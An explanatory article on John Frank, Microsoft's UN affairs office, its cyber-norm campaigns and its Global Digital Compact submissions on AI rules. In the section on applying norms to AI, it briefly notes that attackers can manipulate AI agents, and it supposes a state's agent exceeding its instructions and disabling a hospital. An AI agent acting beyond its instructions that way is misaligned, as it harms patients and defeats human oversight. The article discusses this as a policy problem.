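# John Frank and Microsoft's United Nations affairs office on AI governance

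## John Frank and the opening of Microsoft's UN office

Microsoft has had a standing office at the United Nations since March 2020. John Frank, a lawyer who had by then worked at the company for more than 25 years, set it up in New York and ran it until April 2022. Microsoft first called the team UN Affairs and later United Nations and International Organizations, or UNIO. The team represents Microsoft in an organisation whose members are states.

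That task came to include AI governance, meaning the laws, standards and institutions that governments and others use to try to steer how people build and use artificial intelligence. In September 2024, UN member states adopted the Global Digital Compact, an agreement on digital technology that covers AI, and an advisory body to the UN Secretary-General finished a report on what the UN should do about AI. Frank contributed by setting up the office and arguing for it, but he left Microsoft before the company made its submissions on the Compact and before the advisory body first met. His successor, Chris Sharrock, headed the office during both.

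Only states vote in the General Assembly, so a company has to work with the UN in other ways. It can respond to consultations, as Microsoft (2019) did with written comments on a UN panel's report on digital cooperation, some months before the office opened. It can hold events around the Assembly's high-level week each September, when heads of government come to New York. In *How AI could accelerate global development* (2026), part of a video series that the news outlet GZERO Media makes in partnership with Microsoft, a Microsoft executive discusses AI with an official of the UN Development Programme. A company can also form partnerships, as Microsoft did with the children's agency UNICEF and the University of Cambridge to design the Learning Passport, a remote-learning platform for displaced and refugee children. And it can sell software to UN agencies, which buy it like any other large employer.

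### From Paris to New York

Before his UN role, Frank worked on competition law and European regulation. He joined Microsoft in Paris in September 1994, after practising in San Francisco with the law firm Skadden, according to the United Nations' speaker profile, *John Frank*. His early work covered competition matters before the European Commission, software licensing and internet regulation. According to the UN Foundation's *John Frank*, he led the company's legal and corporate affairs group for Europe, the Middle East and Africa from 1996 to 2002, then spent thirteen years at headquarters as deputy general counsel and chief of staff to Brad Smith, now Microsoft's president. There he ran the digital trust and security group, which included the digital crimes unit and the team for law enforcement and national security. In November 2015 he moved to Brussels to head government affairs for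 the European Union.

Microsoft announced the New York office on 17 January 2020, with Frank to start on 1 March (Microsoft, 2020). He would report directly to Smith, as would Casper Klynge, the Danish diplomat who took over in Brussels. The office would support the Microsoft teams that dealt with the UN "on policy and business issues" and argue for the UN's priorities inside Microsoft.

Frank thought Brussels had prepared him well for the UN. He found the structure familiar because the EU also involves dealing with central institutions and national delegations at once. He did not dwell on the fact that the EU makes binding law, while much of what the UN General Assembly adopts is non-binding. A company's representative in Brussels usually has a bill to try to amend, and this difference may help explain why Frank talked so much about projects and so little about legislation after he moved.

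He stayed for just over two years, mostly under pandemic restrictions. Illumina, a DNA-sequencing company, hired him as its chief public affairs officer from 18 April 2022 (Illumina, 2022).

### Frank's case for the office

Frank gave much the same reasons in three places in 2020: a post on Microsoft's blog on 17 September, an interview that Microsoft published in October, and an interview with the United States Council for International Business (USCIB), a trade association to which Microsoft belongs. He argued that problems such as climate change, pandemics and insecure networks cross borders, so governments have to cooperate, and that governments cannot solve them alone, so companies and civil society have to take part as well. He also said that Microsoft already worked with UN bodies on many of these problems, and that the people who handle them at the UN keep working after the September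 crowds leave, so the company should be there all year.

Frank called the second step "multistakeholder", meaning that companies, civil society and experts take part alongside governments. "Multilateral" describes dealings among governments, which is how the UN does most of its formal business. Frank wanted both. His favourite multistakeholder examples were the Paris Call, a set of principles for security in cyberspace, and the Christchurch Call, against terrorist content online. National governments started both outside the UN and chose to invite companies in. The two calls show that such arrangements can attract signatures, but they are weaker evidence that the UN can work in the same way, because any member state there may object to a company's presence.

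Companies can also be needed for projects without being needed to write the rules. A broadband project in rural Kenya plainly goes better with engineers and lenders involved, but that doesn't mean the engineers' employer should help draft the telecommunications law. Frank mostly argued for involving companies in projects. He told Microsoft's interviewer that they should show up to work on projects together, not just to talk about policy. But he also wanted a part in policy, and told USCIB that the industry had "important work" to do on new regulatory frameworks, having not always earned the trust of political leaders.

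The blog post named seven priorities for the 75th General Assembly:

- human rights
- environmental sustainability
- defending democracy and "cyberpeace", which included clear rules for how states behave in cyberspace
- decent work and economic growth, with a target of helping 25 million people acquire digital skills
- quality education
- broadband, with a target of 40 million people across Africa, Latin America and Asia by 2022
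- digitally empowering UN organisations themselves

The list does not include AI governance, and AI does not come up in the post or the two interviews. The closest Frank came was "computer and data science", which he wanted UN agencies to use more. He gave USCIB six of the seven areas, leaving out the last, digital empowerment of the UN. That priority has the most direct commercial side, and it later became the largest of Microsoft's public commitments to the UN.

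Frank also called for reform of global institutions, which he thought the crises of 2020 had shown to be fragile. He did not say how to reform them, and wrote that governments had yet to work out the solutions.

Frank said of Microsoft's decision to open a UN office, "I think we're the first." USCIB's interviewer offered some support for this, calling the decision unique among the association's members. Trade associations and individual firms had lobbied the UN for decades without a dedicated office, whereas Microsoft now had a named team with a vice president, working year-round in New York and Geneva. Frank admitted that the idea had drawn "a few puzzled expressions". He also acknowledged the office's limits, saying that Microsoft was not a government and did not pretend to be one, and that "there are some things that we don't get invited to".

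Frank also acknowledged the company's interest. According to Microsoft's *Climate change, the digital divide and public health* (2021), he said at an online panel during the 2021 General Assembly that a more successful UN would be "good for us" and good for the world. He did not explain how Microsoft would benefit, but a company that sells in nearly every country gains from predictable rules and open networks, and the UN was also a Microsoft customer.

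### What Frank said about AI

Frank's public record on AI consists of two written pieces, a speech and a podcast, all from his time in Brussels.

The earliest is a 26 September 2018 post, *AI and us: time to frame the conversation*, listed on his author page on Microsoft's EU policy blog. In February 2019 he gave the opening address at an exhibition of AI tools during a conference in Helsinki. The Council of Europe's *Governing the Game Changer* (2019) records the address in one sentence, which says that Microsoft drew attention to the responsibilities of private actors that develop AI and to their efforts to meet them.

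His fullest statement is an opinion piece published first in German on FOCUS Online and then in English by Microsoft as *The stakes are too high to let facial recognition regulation slide* (2019). Frank argued that high-level ethical principles were not enough and that facial recognition needed binding regulation at once, before a "race to the bottom" set in. He warned of lost privacy, higher error rates for women and racial minorities, and surveillance that could follow anyone anywhere. He proposed that the law require developers to disclose what their systems can and cannot do, and that independent outsiders test those systems for accuracy and bias. Where police, courts, employers or lenders rely on the technology for serious decisions, he wanted the data to be documented and a human to review the outcome.

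Frank opposed a general ban on facial recognition. Microsoft's *Listen Brussels Bytes podcast featuring John Frank* (2020) summarises a January 2020 podcast in which he said that the risks should not lead to an overall ban in Europe and that regulators should look at uses case by case. His two statements are consistent, since he wanted strict conditions on a product that would stay on the market. This position also suited his employer, which sold facial recognition software at the time. That does not make the proposals bad, because disclosure and outside testing would have bound Microsoft too.

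In the opinion piece, Frank looks to Brussels and Berlin for rules and does not mention the UN. Readers could easily miss this, because Microsoft's blog now prints "Vice President for UN Affairs" under posts he wrote as early as 2017, when he still worked on EU affairs. Microsoft's main policy blog lists two posts by him from his New York years, one introducing the office and one from April 2021 on internet connectivity. Interviews collected in GZERO Media's *John Frank* cover recovery from the pandemic and whether GDP should count the cost of pollution. This evidence shows that Frank had a view on European regulation of one AI product, but it does not show that he had one on global AI governance, which others at Microsoft later took up through the office he built.

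### The team and its later heads

The office Frank introduced in September 2020 had eight named members, including himself, in three cities. Lani Cossette, who had worked with him in Brussels, became chief of staff in New York, and Jamal Edwards joined from Microsoft's digital diplomacy team. Jean-Yves Art and Daniel Akinmade Emejulu stayed in Geneva, where they dealt with the UN's offices there and with the OECD, the Paris-based organisation of mostly rich economies. The other three members, Steve Crown and Bernard Shen in Seattle and Michael Karimian in New York, were human rights specialists.

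Sharrock had arrived by June 2022. Ainsworth (2022) listed him among that month's appointments in *Who's who in #globaldev*, a column on the development news site Devex. He came from the British civil service, where he had been chief economist of the culture and digital ministry and ambassador to the OECD. According to *Mr. Chris Sharrock*, a profile from the UN's Economic and Social Council (ECOSOC), his team was in New York, Geneva and Paris, and he co-chaired the digital policy committee of the business group that advises the OECD. He also sat on the board of USCIB.

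The office thus moved some way from its founding plan. It had opened in New York, but its head, Christopher Sharrock, came to be based in Paris, according to the World Meteorological Organization's *Christopher Sharrock*. Paris is home to the OECD, which adopted principles on AI in 2019, well before the General Assembly took up the subject in earnest, so a company interested in AI rules had good reason to be there. AI had meanwhile entered the staff's job descriptions. RegHorizon's *Erica Moret* describes the work of the team's director in Geneva, a former diplomat, as helping the UN and other organisations through technology, "including Artificial Intelligence".

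It is less certain who leads the office at the end of 2026. Sharrock still held the post at the 2025 Paris Peace Forum, where he warned in GZERO Media's *AI access, policy, and education* of an "exponential divergence" between advanced economies and the Global South. Microsoft does not seem to have announced a successor, and its web page on the UN does not list a head. During the General Assembly of September 2026, more senior executives spoke, including Lisa Monaco, president of Microsoft Global Affairs, in GZERO Media's *How can AI help defend against cyberattacks?* (2026).

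### From "digital empowerment" to the UN80 pledge

The last of Frank's seven priorities, to equip the UN with better technology, has endured the longest. When Microsoft's interviewer asked him in 2020 what success would look like, he first mentioned close work with Tech for Social Impact, the Microsoft team that supplied UN bodies with computing and data science. In January 2026 the company made the same idea a formal pledge.

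The occasion was UN80, a reform programme that Secretary-General António Guterres launched in 2025 to make the UN system cheaper and more efficient. The UN was short of money, and member states had agreed on a package of savings in December. Microsoft's *A renewed commitment to strengthening the United Nations for its next era* sets out four commitments. Microsoft would start an innovation fund for UN80 projects, especially those using AI, and let other companies contribute. It would also offer the UN system special prices until June 2027, give all UN staff free training in digital skills and AI, and recruit other companies, beginning with the consultancy EY, which made a similar pledge of expertise. A new UN80 team at Microsoft would handle contact with the UN.

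Of the four, training has the clearest record of delivery. The UN System Staff College (UNSSC) runs it with the Secretary-General's executive office and Microsoft Elevate, the company's programme for AI skills. According to UNSSC's *AI Skills for UN personnel*, the autumn programme consisted of eight free webinars for staff between 22 September and 17 November 2026, which required no software licence. A parallel course of eight sessions taught Microsoft 365 Copilot, the AI assistant in the company's office software, and required a Copilot licence.

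The monthly webinars began before the pledge, which partly relabelled them. UNSSC's *Empowering UN 2.0 Live Event Series* shows that they had reached their fifth episode by 22 January 2026. That episode taught staff to automate routine work with two Microsoft products, Power Platform and Power Automate. Later episodes covered more general subjects, such as AI agents (systems that carry out multi-step tasks) and the use of data in decisions.

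Microsoft described the fund only as a "multi-million-dollar" investment. It published neither the special prices nor its ordinary ones, so outsiders cannot calculate the discount. As of October 2026, Microsoft's UN page still gave no amounts and listed no project that the fund had paid for. The only partner it named was EY, though it said others "will" join. Agencies may know more from their own contracts, but an outsider cannot tell whether the pledge is mainly a gift or mainly a sales offer with a training programme attached.

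### Should a supplier advise on the rules?

Many people would object on principle to a company that sells technology to the UN also advising it on how to govern technology. *How Microsoft is shaping UN reform through digital infrastructure*, from the digital policy news service Digital Watch, comes close to this objection when it predicts debate over accountability, influence and long-term dependency. It also observes that Microsoft presents the pledge as help with the UN's capacity rather than its policy direction.

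The objection combines worries about conflicts of interest and dependence, and the evidence on each is different. A supplier has a conflict of interest because it gains from rules that suit its products, and officials may be slower to challenge a firm that discounts their software and trains their colleagues. Microsoft cannot easily claim that its diplomacy and sales are separate, because the 2020 announcement joined policy and business in one office and Frank measured the office's success partly by what a supply team achieved.

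Microsoft's better replies are that it has no vote and that diplomats who read its comments know who wrote them. Regulators everywhere also consult the firms they regulate, because those firms know things about their systems that nobody else does. Frank's piece on facial recognition shows that such advice can be useful. He asked for disclosure and outside testing that would have applied to Microsoft, and readers who knew that Microsoft sold the product could give less weight to his resistance to a ban. But readers can make that adjustment only if they know how large the company's interest is, and at the UN they don't, because the fund and the prices are unpublished. This seems a good reason to demand that suppliers disclose their UN contracts alongside their policy submissions, but a poor reason to bar them from making submissions.

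Dependence is the more serious worry. The best-known example involves the International Criminal Court in The Hague, an independent court that has its own treaty and is outside the UN system. In February 2025 the United States imposed sanctions on its prosecutor, Karim Khan. In May the Associated Press reported, citing court staff, that Microsoft had cancelled Khan's email address and that he had moved to Proton Mail, a Swiss service. Microsoft denied ever ceasing or suspending its services to the court, but its statement referred to the "disconnection" of the sanctioned official without saying who had disconnected him. In October the German newspaper Handelsblatt reported that the court would replace its Microsoft office software with openDesk, an open-source package from a company owned by the German government.

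The two accounts conflict less than they seem to, because Microsoft denied cutting off the court, while the Associated Press had reported that one man lost his account. In both, a sanctions decision in Washington affected an international prosecutor's email, and the court later chose a supplier less exposed to American law. Nothing in the affair suggests that Microsoft used its position to win an argument about technology rules. Having a second email provider ready would have helped Khan, but banning suppliers from giving policy advice would not have.

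The court's experience is therefore more relevant to how the UN buys technology than to whom it consults. The court could leave Microsoft, but it is small, and a move by the whole UN system would be far harder. Free courses in Copilot and Power Automate, however useful to the people who take them, add to the difficulty because each automated routine would have to be rebuilt elsewhere. When the special prices end in June 2027, UN agencies will have to negotiate renewal, and their success will depend largely on whether they have kept a workable alternative.

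## Microsoft's campaign for rules in cyberspace

Brad Smith began Microsoft's campaign for governments to accept new rules on hacking in February 2017, three years before the company opened its UN office. Much of what Microsoft has since asked of the UN on security originated in that campaign. Smith wanted governments to turn existing cyber norms into law. These norms are shared expectations of how states should behave in cyberspace, and they are usually not legally binding. In 2015, a UN group of experts from 20 governments had recommended a set of them, including one against damaging another country's critical infrastructure (essential services such as hospitals and power grids).

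### A Geneva Convention for peacetime

Smith made his proposal at the RSA Conference, a yearly gathering of security professionals in San Francisco, and set it out in Microsoft's *The need for a Digital Geneva Convention* (2017). The Fourth Geneva Convention of 1949 protects civilians in wartime, but Smith argued that governments now attacked civilians in peacetime too, as North Korea did in 2014 when it hacked Sony in retaliation for a film. He added that the targets, from undersea cables to laptops, are private property, so company engineers are usually the first to respond.

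Under the convention, governments could not attack companies or critical infrastructure, or hack to steal intellectual property. They would help companies detect and recover from attacks. If their agencies found a software flaw, they would have to report it to the vendor rather than stockpile, sell or exploit it. An independent organisation of experts from governments, companies, universities and civil society would investigate attacks and publish the evidence of which state was responsible, a practice called attribution. Smith modelled the organisation on the International Atomic Energy Agency.

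Governments would probably have given up the most under the rule on software flaws, because their intelligence agencies use unreported flaws to break into foreign networks. The rule would also have given Microsoft the findings of some of the world's best-funded hackers for free. The comparison with the atomic agency is loose, because that agency inspects nuclear sites under agreements with the states that own them, whereas Smith did not propose inspecting the attackers. His organisation would presumably have relied on evidence from the victims' computers.

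Companies would form a "Digital Switzerland" that defended customers everywhere and did not help attack any of them. Smith called this "100 percent defense and zero percent offense".

A commentary carried by the USC Center on Public Diplomacy (2017) said that only two years earlier it had been "unthinkable" that an internet company would invite governments to adopt a convention. Smith took the idea to the UN that November. By 1 December, Microsoft had published a blog post whose title described norms as a "valid and timely option" for making progress towards a convention, but no such convention exists today.

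### The Cybersecurity Tech Accord

The industry's half of the plan did not need any government's consent. *Microsoft Wants a Digital Geneva Convention*, a post on the Michigan Journal of International Law's website, described the Digital Switzerland as perhaps the part most likely to succeed, because companies can set standards for themselves faster than states can agree on them. Fourteen months after Smith's speech, 34 companies signed the Cybersecurity Tech Accord. Inquirer's *Tech firms sign pledge to refrain from helping cyberattacks* (2018) lists Facebook, Oracle, Nokia, Telefonica and BT among them, and Digital Watch's *The Cybersecurity Tech Accord* adds Cisco, Dell and Arm. Digital Trends' *Tech companies pledge to not help governments pull off cyberattacks* noted that Apple, Google and Amazon had not signed at the launch.

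The signatories of the Cybersecurity Tech Accord make four commitments. They will protect users and customers everywhere, whatever the attacker's motive. They will oppose attacks on "innocent citizens and enterprises" and will not help governments launch them. They will give users and developers the information and tools to protect themselves. They will work with one another and with outside researchers to share warnings and handle software flaws.

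The word "innocent" makes the promise narrower than the one Smith first proposed. In November 2017, according to CyberScoop (2017), he wanted companies to say that "we will not help any government attack anyone anywhere". Under the signed text, a company may help a government attack a criminal gang without breaking the promise. The text also does not define who counts as innocent.

In August 2026 the Cybersecurity Tech Accord made this exception explicit in a statement. The group opposes the spread of offensive hacking by governments and rejects "hack back", in which a private victim retaliates against its attacker's systems. But it accepts government-led disruption under clear legal authority, possibly with "lawfully bounded private-sector technical assistance". The exception is sensible, since police can hardly dismantle a criminal network without technical help. Microsoft itself had used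 American court orders to take down 60 web domains in 49 countries by early 2017. Still, limiting help to what is lawful is a weaker safeguard than "zero percent", because the government that wants the help also writes the law.

The Cybersecurity Tech Accord has grown since 2018, though not steadily. Its *Year 8 Report*, from June 2026, gives 150 signatories, 60% of them in North America. An earlier announcement gave 162.

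### The Paris Call

French President Emmanuel Macron launched the Paris Call for Trust and Security in Cyberspace on 12 November 2018. Microsoft supported it from the start, and Smith spoke for the company in Paris. New America's *Five Things You Need to Know About France's New Cyber Norm Proposal* (2018) reports that Macron's speech described a split between "Californian cyberspace and Chinese cyberspace" and urged liberal democracies to take charge of regulating the internet.

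Supporters of the Call agree to cooperate on nine aims, which the French Foreign Ministry published with the text:

- preventing and recovering from attacks that threaten serious harm to people or critical infrastructure
- protecting the "public core" of the internet, on which everyone's access depends
- resisting foreign interference in elections through hacking
- preventing the theft of intellectual property by hacking for commercial advantage
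- stopping the spread of malicious software and techniques
- making digital products more secure throughout their lives and supply chains
- improving everyone's basic security habits, or "cyber hygiene"
- preventing companies and other private actors from hacking back
- promoting international norms of responsible behaviour

Several of these aims match Smith's convention, but France left out his most demanding ideas. The Call has no attribution body, and on software flaws it only favours "responsible and coordinated disclosure". It adds the aim of restraining companies from hacking back. It creates no new law, and its supporters only reaffirm that existing international law applies online.

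Microsoft's *An important step toward peace and security in the digital world* (2018) reported 370 signatories at the Paris Call's launch, including 51 governments, among them all 28 then-members of the European Union and 27 of NATO's 29 members. The number of states reached 74 within a year and 78 in 2020. The Call's own list, *The supporters*, had 81 in June 2025, so states have nearly stopped joining.

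The United States did not sign at first. Taheran, writing for the Arms Control Association, attributed this to a reluctance to limit the country's options for cyberweapons. The United States joined in November 2021, at the same time as the EU as an institution, according to EU Reporter's *President von der Leyen announces the EU will join the Paris Call* (2021). China, Russia, India, Brazil, Iran and North Korea are absent from the 2025 list, but China's Huawei and Russia's Kaspersky Lab did sign.

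Frank promoted the Call while he was still in Brussels. In Microsoft's *Paris Call* (2019), an article for its first anniversary, he reported that supporters had nearly tripled to more than 1,000. He mainly urged the United States government to sign. More than 130 American organisations and public authorities already had, including the states of Colorado, Virginia and Washington, and some local governments had joined after ransomware attacks on American cities. Frank wrote that the Call repeated norms the United States had already endorsed and added only one, on protecting elections, which it "should find easy to support". The United States signed two years later, under another president, but nothing shows that Frank's appeal influenced the decision.

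The article also says that Microsoft and the Alliance for Securing Democracy, a research and advocacy group, set up a community of supporters to collect good practice against election interference, and that the company worked on cyber hygiene with the Tech Accord and three non-profit groups. Frank did not say that he ran any of these projects, and Microsoft did not mention the Call when it announced his move to New York two months later. Once there, he was not the company's main author on the UN's cyber negotiations. Microsoft's 2021 posts about them carry the names of Kate O'Sullivan and Kaja Ciglic, of its digital diplomacy team.

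### Norms first, then perhaps a treaty

In his 2020 interview with USCIB, the interviewer told Frank that members worried about efforts by Russia, China and others to secure a binding UN agreement on cybersecurity, and asked how to build support for the view that such an agreement "risks doing more harm than good". Frank neither endorsed nor rejected that view. He said that more countries first had to be able to take part in the discussion, and that governments should develop "more concrete norms and practices" from principles they had already agreed on. These steps, he said, had to come before "we can evaluate how to approach new legal instruments".

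Smith and Frank both treated the 2015 norms as a foundation for binding rules. Smith had said in 2017 that the time for those rules had come, whereas Frank put them at the end of a sequence with no dates, which left open whether governments would ever have to adopt them. Frank's position was much easier for an American trade association to accept.

It had also become clearer who was likely to write a treaty. In its 2026 report the Tech Accord, which Microsoft helped to launch, attacks a proposal by Russia, China, North Korea and Iran for a UN treaty on the security of information technology. It warns that the treaty would give governments "sweeping powers over the Internet, data flows, and digital infrastructure". The group makes similar complaints about the UN convention on cybercrime, which more than 70 states signed in Vietnam in October 2025. Opposing treaties that empower governments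 is consistent with wanting one that restrains them, but Smith's original proposal did not address the fact that a company that calls for a treaty does not get to draft it.

### What Microsoft later asked of states

Microsoft no longer asked for a convention by the time the UN was preparing the Pact for the Future, the wider agreement to which the Global Digital Compact is attached. In its written input, Microsoft asked that the Pact commit all states not to undermine the networks of critical infrastructure, such as energy, water, food and medical care. It also wanted states to stop criminals on their territory from attacking these networks, and to recognise cloud services (computing that a customer rents from a provider's data centres) as critical infrastructure in their own right, protected under international law.

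The company asked governments to share good practice on attributing cyberattacks. It suggested that they follow a uniform process, describe the harm done and the norms broken, and seek help from outside experts such as the CyberPeace Institute, a non-profit organisation with a method for measuring the harm from attacks. Governments would then do the work that Smith had wanted to give to an independent body. Microsoft also asked that international institutions uphold the rules within their mandates, and praised the International Criminal Court for accepting responsibility for investigating war crimes committed by hacking.

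Suppose hackers working for one state break into a cloud company in a second state and disable servers that hold the records of a hospital in a third. Doctors cannot see test results, and the hospital postpones operations. Under the existing norms, the hospital's government has a good complaint, because medical care is critical infrastructure by almost any definition. But the norm against damaging critical infrastructure concerns intentional damage. The attacking state can reply that it wanted another customer's files and did not know about the hospital. It can also say that it hit only a commercial data centre, which the second state may not classify as critical.

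Microsoft's proposal would remove most of that defence. The cloud company would be off limits to attack, so nobody would need to prove what the attackers knew about its customers. The two injured governments could investigate by a common method and publish a joint finding that covered the postponed operations as well as the technical evidence. The attacking state could still deny everything, and no court or inspector would automatically take up the case. The organisation Smith proposed in 2017 would have added a neutral investigator but no penalty.

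States may also hesitate over the cloud proposal because the same provider may serve a hospital, a bank and a defence ministry. A government at war will not readily agree that the ministry's data are untouchable because of the provider's other customers. The proposal favours Microsoft, one of the largest cloud companies. It would grant protected status without placing any matching duty on providers, such as keeping a hospital's records separate from riskier customers' data or restoring them within a set time. The case for protecting the hospital is still strong, and such a duty would make the proposal easier to accept.

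Microsoft asked for less in 2025, during the UN's twenty-year review of the World Summit on the Information Society (WSIS+20). It first sought explicit references to attribution. In its comments on a later draft, it asked only for two things on security: training and support for poorer countries, and cooperation between national incident-response teams, the specialists who help contain an attack. Such teams would help the hospital sooner than any diplomatic finding, and few governments would object to them.

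### Who gets into the UN's cyber talks

States negotiate these norms in the General Assembly's bodies, and companies take part on terms that states set. The main forum until 2025 was the Open-Ended Working Group, so called because any member state could join. In 2020, USCIB's interviewer called Microsoft an active contributor to it. The second such group finished its work in 2025, and the UN replaced it with a permanent body, the Global Mechanism. The new body held an organisational session in March 2026 and planned its first formal meeting for July.

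Under the Mechanism's rules, a member state can object to a company or other non-governmental participant attending plenary meetings and review conferences. In July 2026 more than 30 organisations and experts, including Microsoft and the Tech Accord, protested at an "unprecedented number" of such objections in Global Partners Digital's *Joint Multistakeholder Statement on the Objections to the Participation of Stakeholders* (2026). They said that a single state had raised a large majority of the objections without giving reasons. They did not name the state or the organisations it had objected to, so the statement does not show whether Microsoft or the Tech Accord was among them.

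Outside experts can still speak in the Mechanism's informal thematic groups, where the objections do not apply. The signatories replied that advice is far less useful after governments have already negotiated the outcome. They are right about the timing, but they conceded that states are entitled to object, and the rules only encourage states to use that right "judiciously".

The Mechanism also decides by consensus, and the Tech Accord complains that this will produce agreements no stronger than the least willing state will accept, which seems likely. But consensus also lets governments that oppose the treaty Russia and China want block it, which benefits the Accord's members.

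### Applying the norms to AI

The Tech Accord began to apply its principles to AI agents in a series of blog posts in October 2025. An agent can help defenders by finding an intrusion and responding without waiting for a person. But attackers can manipulate an agent, and it can escalate a conflict by mistake. The group recommended that developers build in security from the start, that outsiders be able to audit an agent's decisions, and that agents be required to get a person's approval before acting in high-risk settings. It also wanted international standards to keep agents within the norms of responsible behaviour.

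Its August 2026 statement says that AI speeds up the search for software flaws and the writing of code to exploit them, leaving less time for human judgement, legal review and diplomacy before someone retaliates. This strengthens the case against hacking back, since a company that retaliates in minutes has little chance to check whom it is attacking. It also makes slow, careful attribution more necessary but harder to defend.

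Norms written for states are hard to apply to AI agents. A state breaks the norm on critical infrastructure when it carries out or knowingly supports an attack. If its agent exceeds its instructions and disables a hospital, the state can say that it neither intended nor knew of the attack. Requiring human approval would help, because a person would then have made the decision.

Diplomats had begun discussing the subject by the summer of 2026. France and the Paris Peace Forum, a yearly conference whose board includes Sharrock as Microsoft's representative, organised a roundtable on AI in cyberspace to coincide with the Global Mechanism's first substantive plenary. They presented the problem chiefly as a lack of capacity, because many states don't have the expertise to follow the threat or to use the same models to defend themselves.

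### Companies as makers of norms

Political scientists call those who promote a new norm "norm entrepreneurs". Louise Marie Hurel and Luisa Cruz Lobato have studied Microsoft in that role, as have Robert Gorwa and Anton Peez. The usual argument for letting companies take this role, which Smith also makes, is that they own and repair much of what states attack. They have evidence that governments lack, and customers in many countries give them a reason to oppose attacks from any side.

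Critics respond that the pledges place heavier demands on states than on companies. This is true of Smith's 2017 plan, in which a treaty would have obliged governments to report software flaws, while vendors would only have promised each other to supply the patches. The imbalance is reasonable for attacks, because national law can already punish a company that hacks, but no comparable authority can punish states. It is harder to justify for product security, because a government that reports a flaw it could have exploited gains little if the vendor takes a year to fix it. The digital rights group Access Now supported the Paris Call while insisting that companies "must take responsibility for poor security decisions".

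Neither kind of promise has much enforcement behind it. A recent example is the Pall Mall Process, a British and French effort to restrain the trade in commercial hacking tools, which produced a voluntary code for governments. The process builds on the Paris Call, according to the French Foreign Ministry's *Joint Communiqué of France and the United Kingdom on the Paris Conference* (2025). The Tech Accord's 2026 report cites a Ukrainian study that found little evidence that any country that signed the code had changed its behaviour. Spyware companies or their infrastructure were still present in seven of the signatories, including France and the United States.

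Defenders of voluntary norms reply that even weak ones give governments a shared standard for criticising attacks, and that attribution makes violations embarrassing. But Microsoft told the UN that attribution alone may not deter every state, and called it a foundation for further measures. Smith's best example of progress was the 2015 agreement between the United States and China not to steal intellectual property by hacking, which the G20 affirmed two months later. The agreement suggests that states can move quickly when they want to, but it came from hard bargaining between two governments, which a corporate pledge cannot replace.

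The German Marshall Fund's *The Paris Call and Activating Global Cyber Norms* attributes the Call's strength to helping its supporters acquire the skills to put norms into practice. The Fund, an American think tank that supports the Call, nevertheless recommended concrete goals for each of the Call's working groups. The Tech Accord could use concrete goals too. Its founders promised in 2018 to report publicly on their progress, but the 2026 report mostly describes events, statements and consultations. It omits how quickly each member fixes the flaws that others report to it and which government operations, if any, members have assisted. Companies could publish much of this information without waiting for a treaty.

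## What Microsoft asked for in the Global Digital Compact

Microsoft sent the UN its main written requests on the Global Digital Compact in April 2023, a year after John Frank had left the company. It wanted flexible rules for AI, freer movement of data between countries, internet access for everyone, and a role for companies in shaping the text. By then the UN had been working towards an agreement on digital technology for nearly four years, and Microsoft had taken part almost from the start.

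### From a UN panel to the Compact

In June 2019, a panel of 20 experts advising Secretary-General António Guterres on digital cooperation published *The Age of Digital Interdependence*. Melinda Gates and Jack Ma, a founder of the Chinese online retailer Alibaba, chaired the panel, according to the United Nations' *High-Level-Panel for Digital Cooperation Launches Report & Recommendations*. The panel recommended audits and certification schemes to check whether AI systems meet engineering and ethical standards. It also proposed a Global Commitment on Digital Trust and Security and a stronger Internet Governance Forum (IGF), a yearly UN meeting where companies and campaigners speak alongside governments.

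Microsoft welcomed most of this when it replied in September. It supported the Global Commitment and wanted the UN to help pay for the stronger IGF, but didn't want the forum to become a place where governments negotiate texts. It was more cautious about AI. It wrote that audits and certification would be helpful, but that "locking in such mechanisms may be premature" at that stage of the technology. It suggested that companies and governments share good practice, and that the UN join work already under way at the OECD.

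That same year, Frank was asking European governments to require independent tests of facial recognition. The two views are compatible, because a laboratory can measure how often a face-matching program makes mistakes, but in 2019 there was no agreed test for AI in general. Still, Microsoft seems to have been more willing to accept binding checks in Europe, where new laws were likely anyway, than at the UN.

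Guterres presented his response, the Roadmap for Digital Cooperation, in June 2020, Frank's fourth month in New York. To prepare it, the UN had set up discussion groups and picked "champions" to coordinate them, partly for their experience and earlier dealings with the panel, according to the United Nations' *Roadmap for Digital Cooperation*. Microsoft was a co-champion for digital trust and security. Devex's *UN outlines plan to unite isolated digitalization efforts* also lists it in the AI group, with OpenAI and the UN's data laboratory, Global Pulse. Guterres scaled back the proposed Global Commitment, asking UN officials only to keep exploring with member states "whether and how" to pursue a joint statement, according to the United Nations' *Promoting trust and security in the digital environment*.

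In 2021 Guterres proposed the Compact in *Our Common Agenda*, a report on the future of international cooperation. Consultations ran from January to June 2023 and included written comments and eight sessions on single subjects such as AI and data protection. Chris Sharrock headed Microsoft's UN office by then. The ambassadors of Sweden and Zambia led states' negotiations over successive drafts in 2024. The Friedrich Naumann Foundation's *Global Digital Compact adopted by UN Member States* (2024) reports that more than ten states broke the "silence procedure", under which a draft counts as agreed unless someone objects before a deadline. Russia submitted an amendment to the Pact for the Future during the opening of the summit. The General Assembly adopted the Pact, with the Compact as an annex, without a vote on 22 September 2024.

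### Three principles for AI rules

In its April 2023 comments, Microsoft (2023) accepted that AI needed new laws, because "not all organizations will adopt responsible practices voluntarily". It wanted those laws to be risk-based, focused on outcomes, adaptable, and aligned with international norms and standards.

A risk-based law checks the most dangerous uses most closely. A hospital's diagnostic system might need testing before any doctor relies on it, while a program that recommends songs would need almost none. This is sensible, but a single general-purpose model can help with both jobs. Microsoft wanted safeguards on "the highest risk applications", which suggests that regulators should assess each use rather than the underlying model. The hospital could then have to do much of the work of proving the system safe, although the developer knows more about how the model behaves.

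Under an outcomes-focused law, the government sets the result a company must achieve and lets the company choose the method. A government might forbid recruitment software from rejecting women more often than equally qualified men, but let developers decide how to test for this. The government would not have to rewrite the law whenever testing methods improved. But the approach works only if the regulator can measure the result. When a harm is rare or takes years to appear, officials may do better with rules about method, such as a duty to keep records of each decision.

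Adaptable laws are ones governments can adjust as the technology changes, and aligned laws build on texts that many countries share, such as the OECD's principles. If Brazil and Japan based their documentation rules on one standard, a developer could write a single safety file for both, which would help small developers as well as large ones. But most governments at the UN don't belong to the OECD, so they would be adopting standards they had little part in writing.

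### Data, connectivity and a part in the drafting

Microsoft asked that the Compact recognise "trusted cross-border data flows and regulatory harmonization" as indispensable to growth, innovation and cybersecurity. It also wanted a transparent procedure for governments that request data, and international legal frameworks to settle conflicts between national laws. For example, if a clinic in Malawi keeps its patient records in a data centre in South Africa, both countries' privacy laws may apply, and the police in one country may demand files that the other's law protects.

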